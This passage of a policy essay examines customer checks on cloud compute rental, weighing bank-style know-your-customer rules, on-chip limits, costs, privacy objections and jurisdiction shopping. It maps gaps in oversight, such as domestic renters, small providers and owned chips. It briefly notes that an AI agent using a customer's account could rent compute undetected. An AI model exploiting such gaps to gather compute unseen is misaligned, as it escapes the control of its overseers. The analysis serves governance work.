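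Decentralised rental is harder to supervise. A person who rents out one server can't tell whether the customer is renting 200 others elsewhere. A marketplace such as Vast.ai handles all orders on its site and could limit each customer's total rentals there, but a network without a central operator has no obvious company to enforce such a limit. The main obstacle to an inference burst on scattered machines is finding enough of them, since 2,048 H100s would fill 256 servers.

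Checks on rental also don't cover chips that the user owns. This matters far more for leading AI companies, which can divert their own machines to a sudden burst, than for newcomers, who can't buy and install thousands of chips in time. Heim and colleagues warn that a company that is both provider and customer has a strong incentive to report falsely, and they suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report very large clusters, including their own.

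Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits into the chips, such as making them stop after a set amount of computation unless the owner obtains a new licence. This would cover both owned and rented chips, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. Some chips have also got past controls on sales. Investigators or journalists sometimes learn where chips went only long after delivery, and Nvidia B300s were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

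### What banks' experience suggests

American banks have to identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, examine risky ones more closely and report suspicious activity. The history of these rules suggests that they need enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

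Financial-crime rules are expensive to enforce and comply with. The US government's 2024 budget gave FinCEN $229 million. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Allison and Triolo put the global market for rented cloud infrastructure at about $180 billion in 2024. Finance is a much bigger industry, so checks on cloud customers would cost far less in total, but the comparison is a good reason not to make bank-style checks on every small rental.

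These figures measure how much banks report and spend, not how much crime they prevent, so they are weak evidence that similar checks would stop a dangerous burst. A bank can also sometimes freeze money after a suspicious transfer, but a cloud company can't undo a computation, so it would have to do more of its checking before the sale.

### A burst by a domestic customer

Most recent US proposals depend on who the customer is, not on how much compute anyone may rent. The Commerce Department (2024) proposed identity checks only on foreign persons, and the Remote Access Security Act would also cover only them. The November export rule depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered.

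An American group that rented 2,048 H100s in Ohio for a day would trigger none of these measures, even if all were in force, so it would not need a front company or a foreign provider. An AI agent using an American customer's account could also go undetected.

Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic customers who use enough compute to train the most advanced models. This would probably require a new law. The emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply to dealings with foreigners, and the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from American companies but does not provide for continuous oversight. Even with a new law, a threshold designed for the most advanced models would miss the Ohio group. Covering that group would require a low capacity limit for customers of every nationality.

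### Objections

The privacy objection is strongest outside the United States. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned in a report to President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Other governments may also dislike giving the US government the power to cut off a customer in their country. The fear of surveillance has some basis, since in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts.

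In a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that customer checks would show the government who rents compute, not what they do with it, and that banks already share similar information. This addresses the concern about private content but not the one about trade secrets, because the size and timing of a rental can reveal a company's plans. Providers could share less by reporting only when they have good reason to suspect a violation, as Heim and colleagues suggest. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, with cloud companies only confirming that they did.

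Cloud companies have objected to the cost of identity checks, and their resistance helped to stall the first American plan to require them, early in the Biden administration. An advisory committee on telecommunications security also criticised checks on all foreign customers as ineffective against hackers and bad for American competitiveness. Microsoft, however, has called for checks on customers who use large amounts of compute for AI.

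A high threshold keeps costs down because it affects few customers. A capacity limit of about 750 H100s would affect many more, but each check could still cost little compared with the rental. A $500 check would add about 1 per cent to the $54,000 price of renting 758 H100s for a day, but it would cost more than 150 times the price of renting a single H100 for an hour.

The burden would be heavier for small providers because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of staff and software. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could strengthen the hyperscalers. They suggest common standards and free software, which would reduce the cost of monitoring but not the work of investigating suspicious customers. Exempting small providers would reduce their burden further, but people who wanted to avoid the checks could then rent from them. Even a modest provider could host a burst,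 since half a megawatt of B300s is enough to exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

Egan and Heim also worry that strict rules in one country would drive customers to another, as do Heim and colleagues. Both groups would like an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. Governments share an interest in stopping terrorist finance, but some may see lax compute rules as a way to attract investment. A long-term customer that moves abroad has to transfer its data, and its staff may have to learn a new system. Someone who needs to run open-weight models for a day has much less to move, so a foreign provider with spare chips could undermine a domestic limit even if most established customers stayed.
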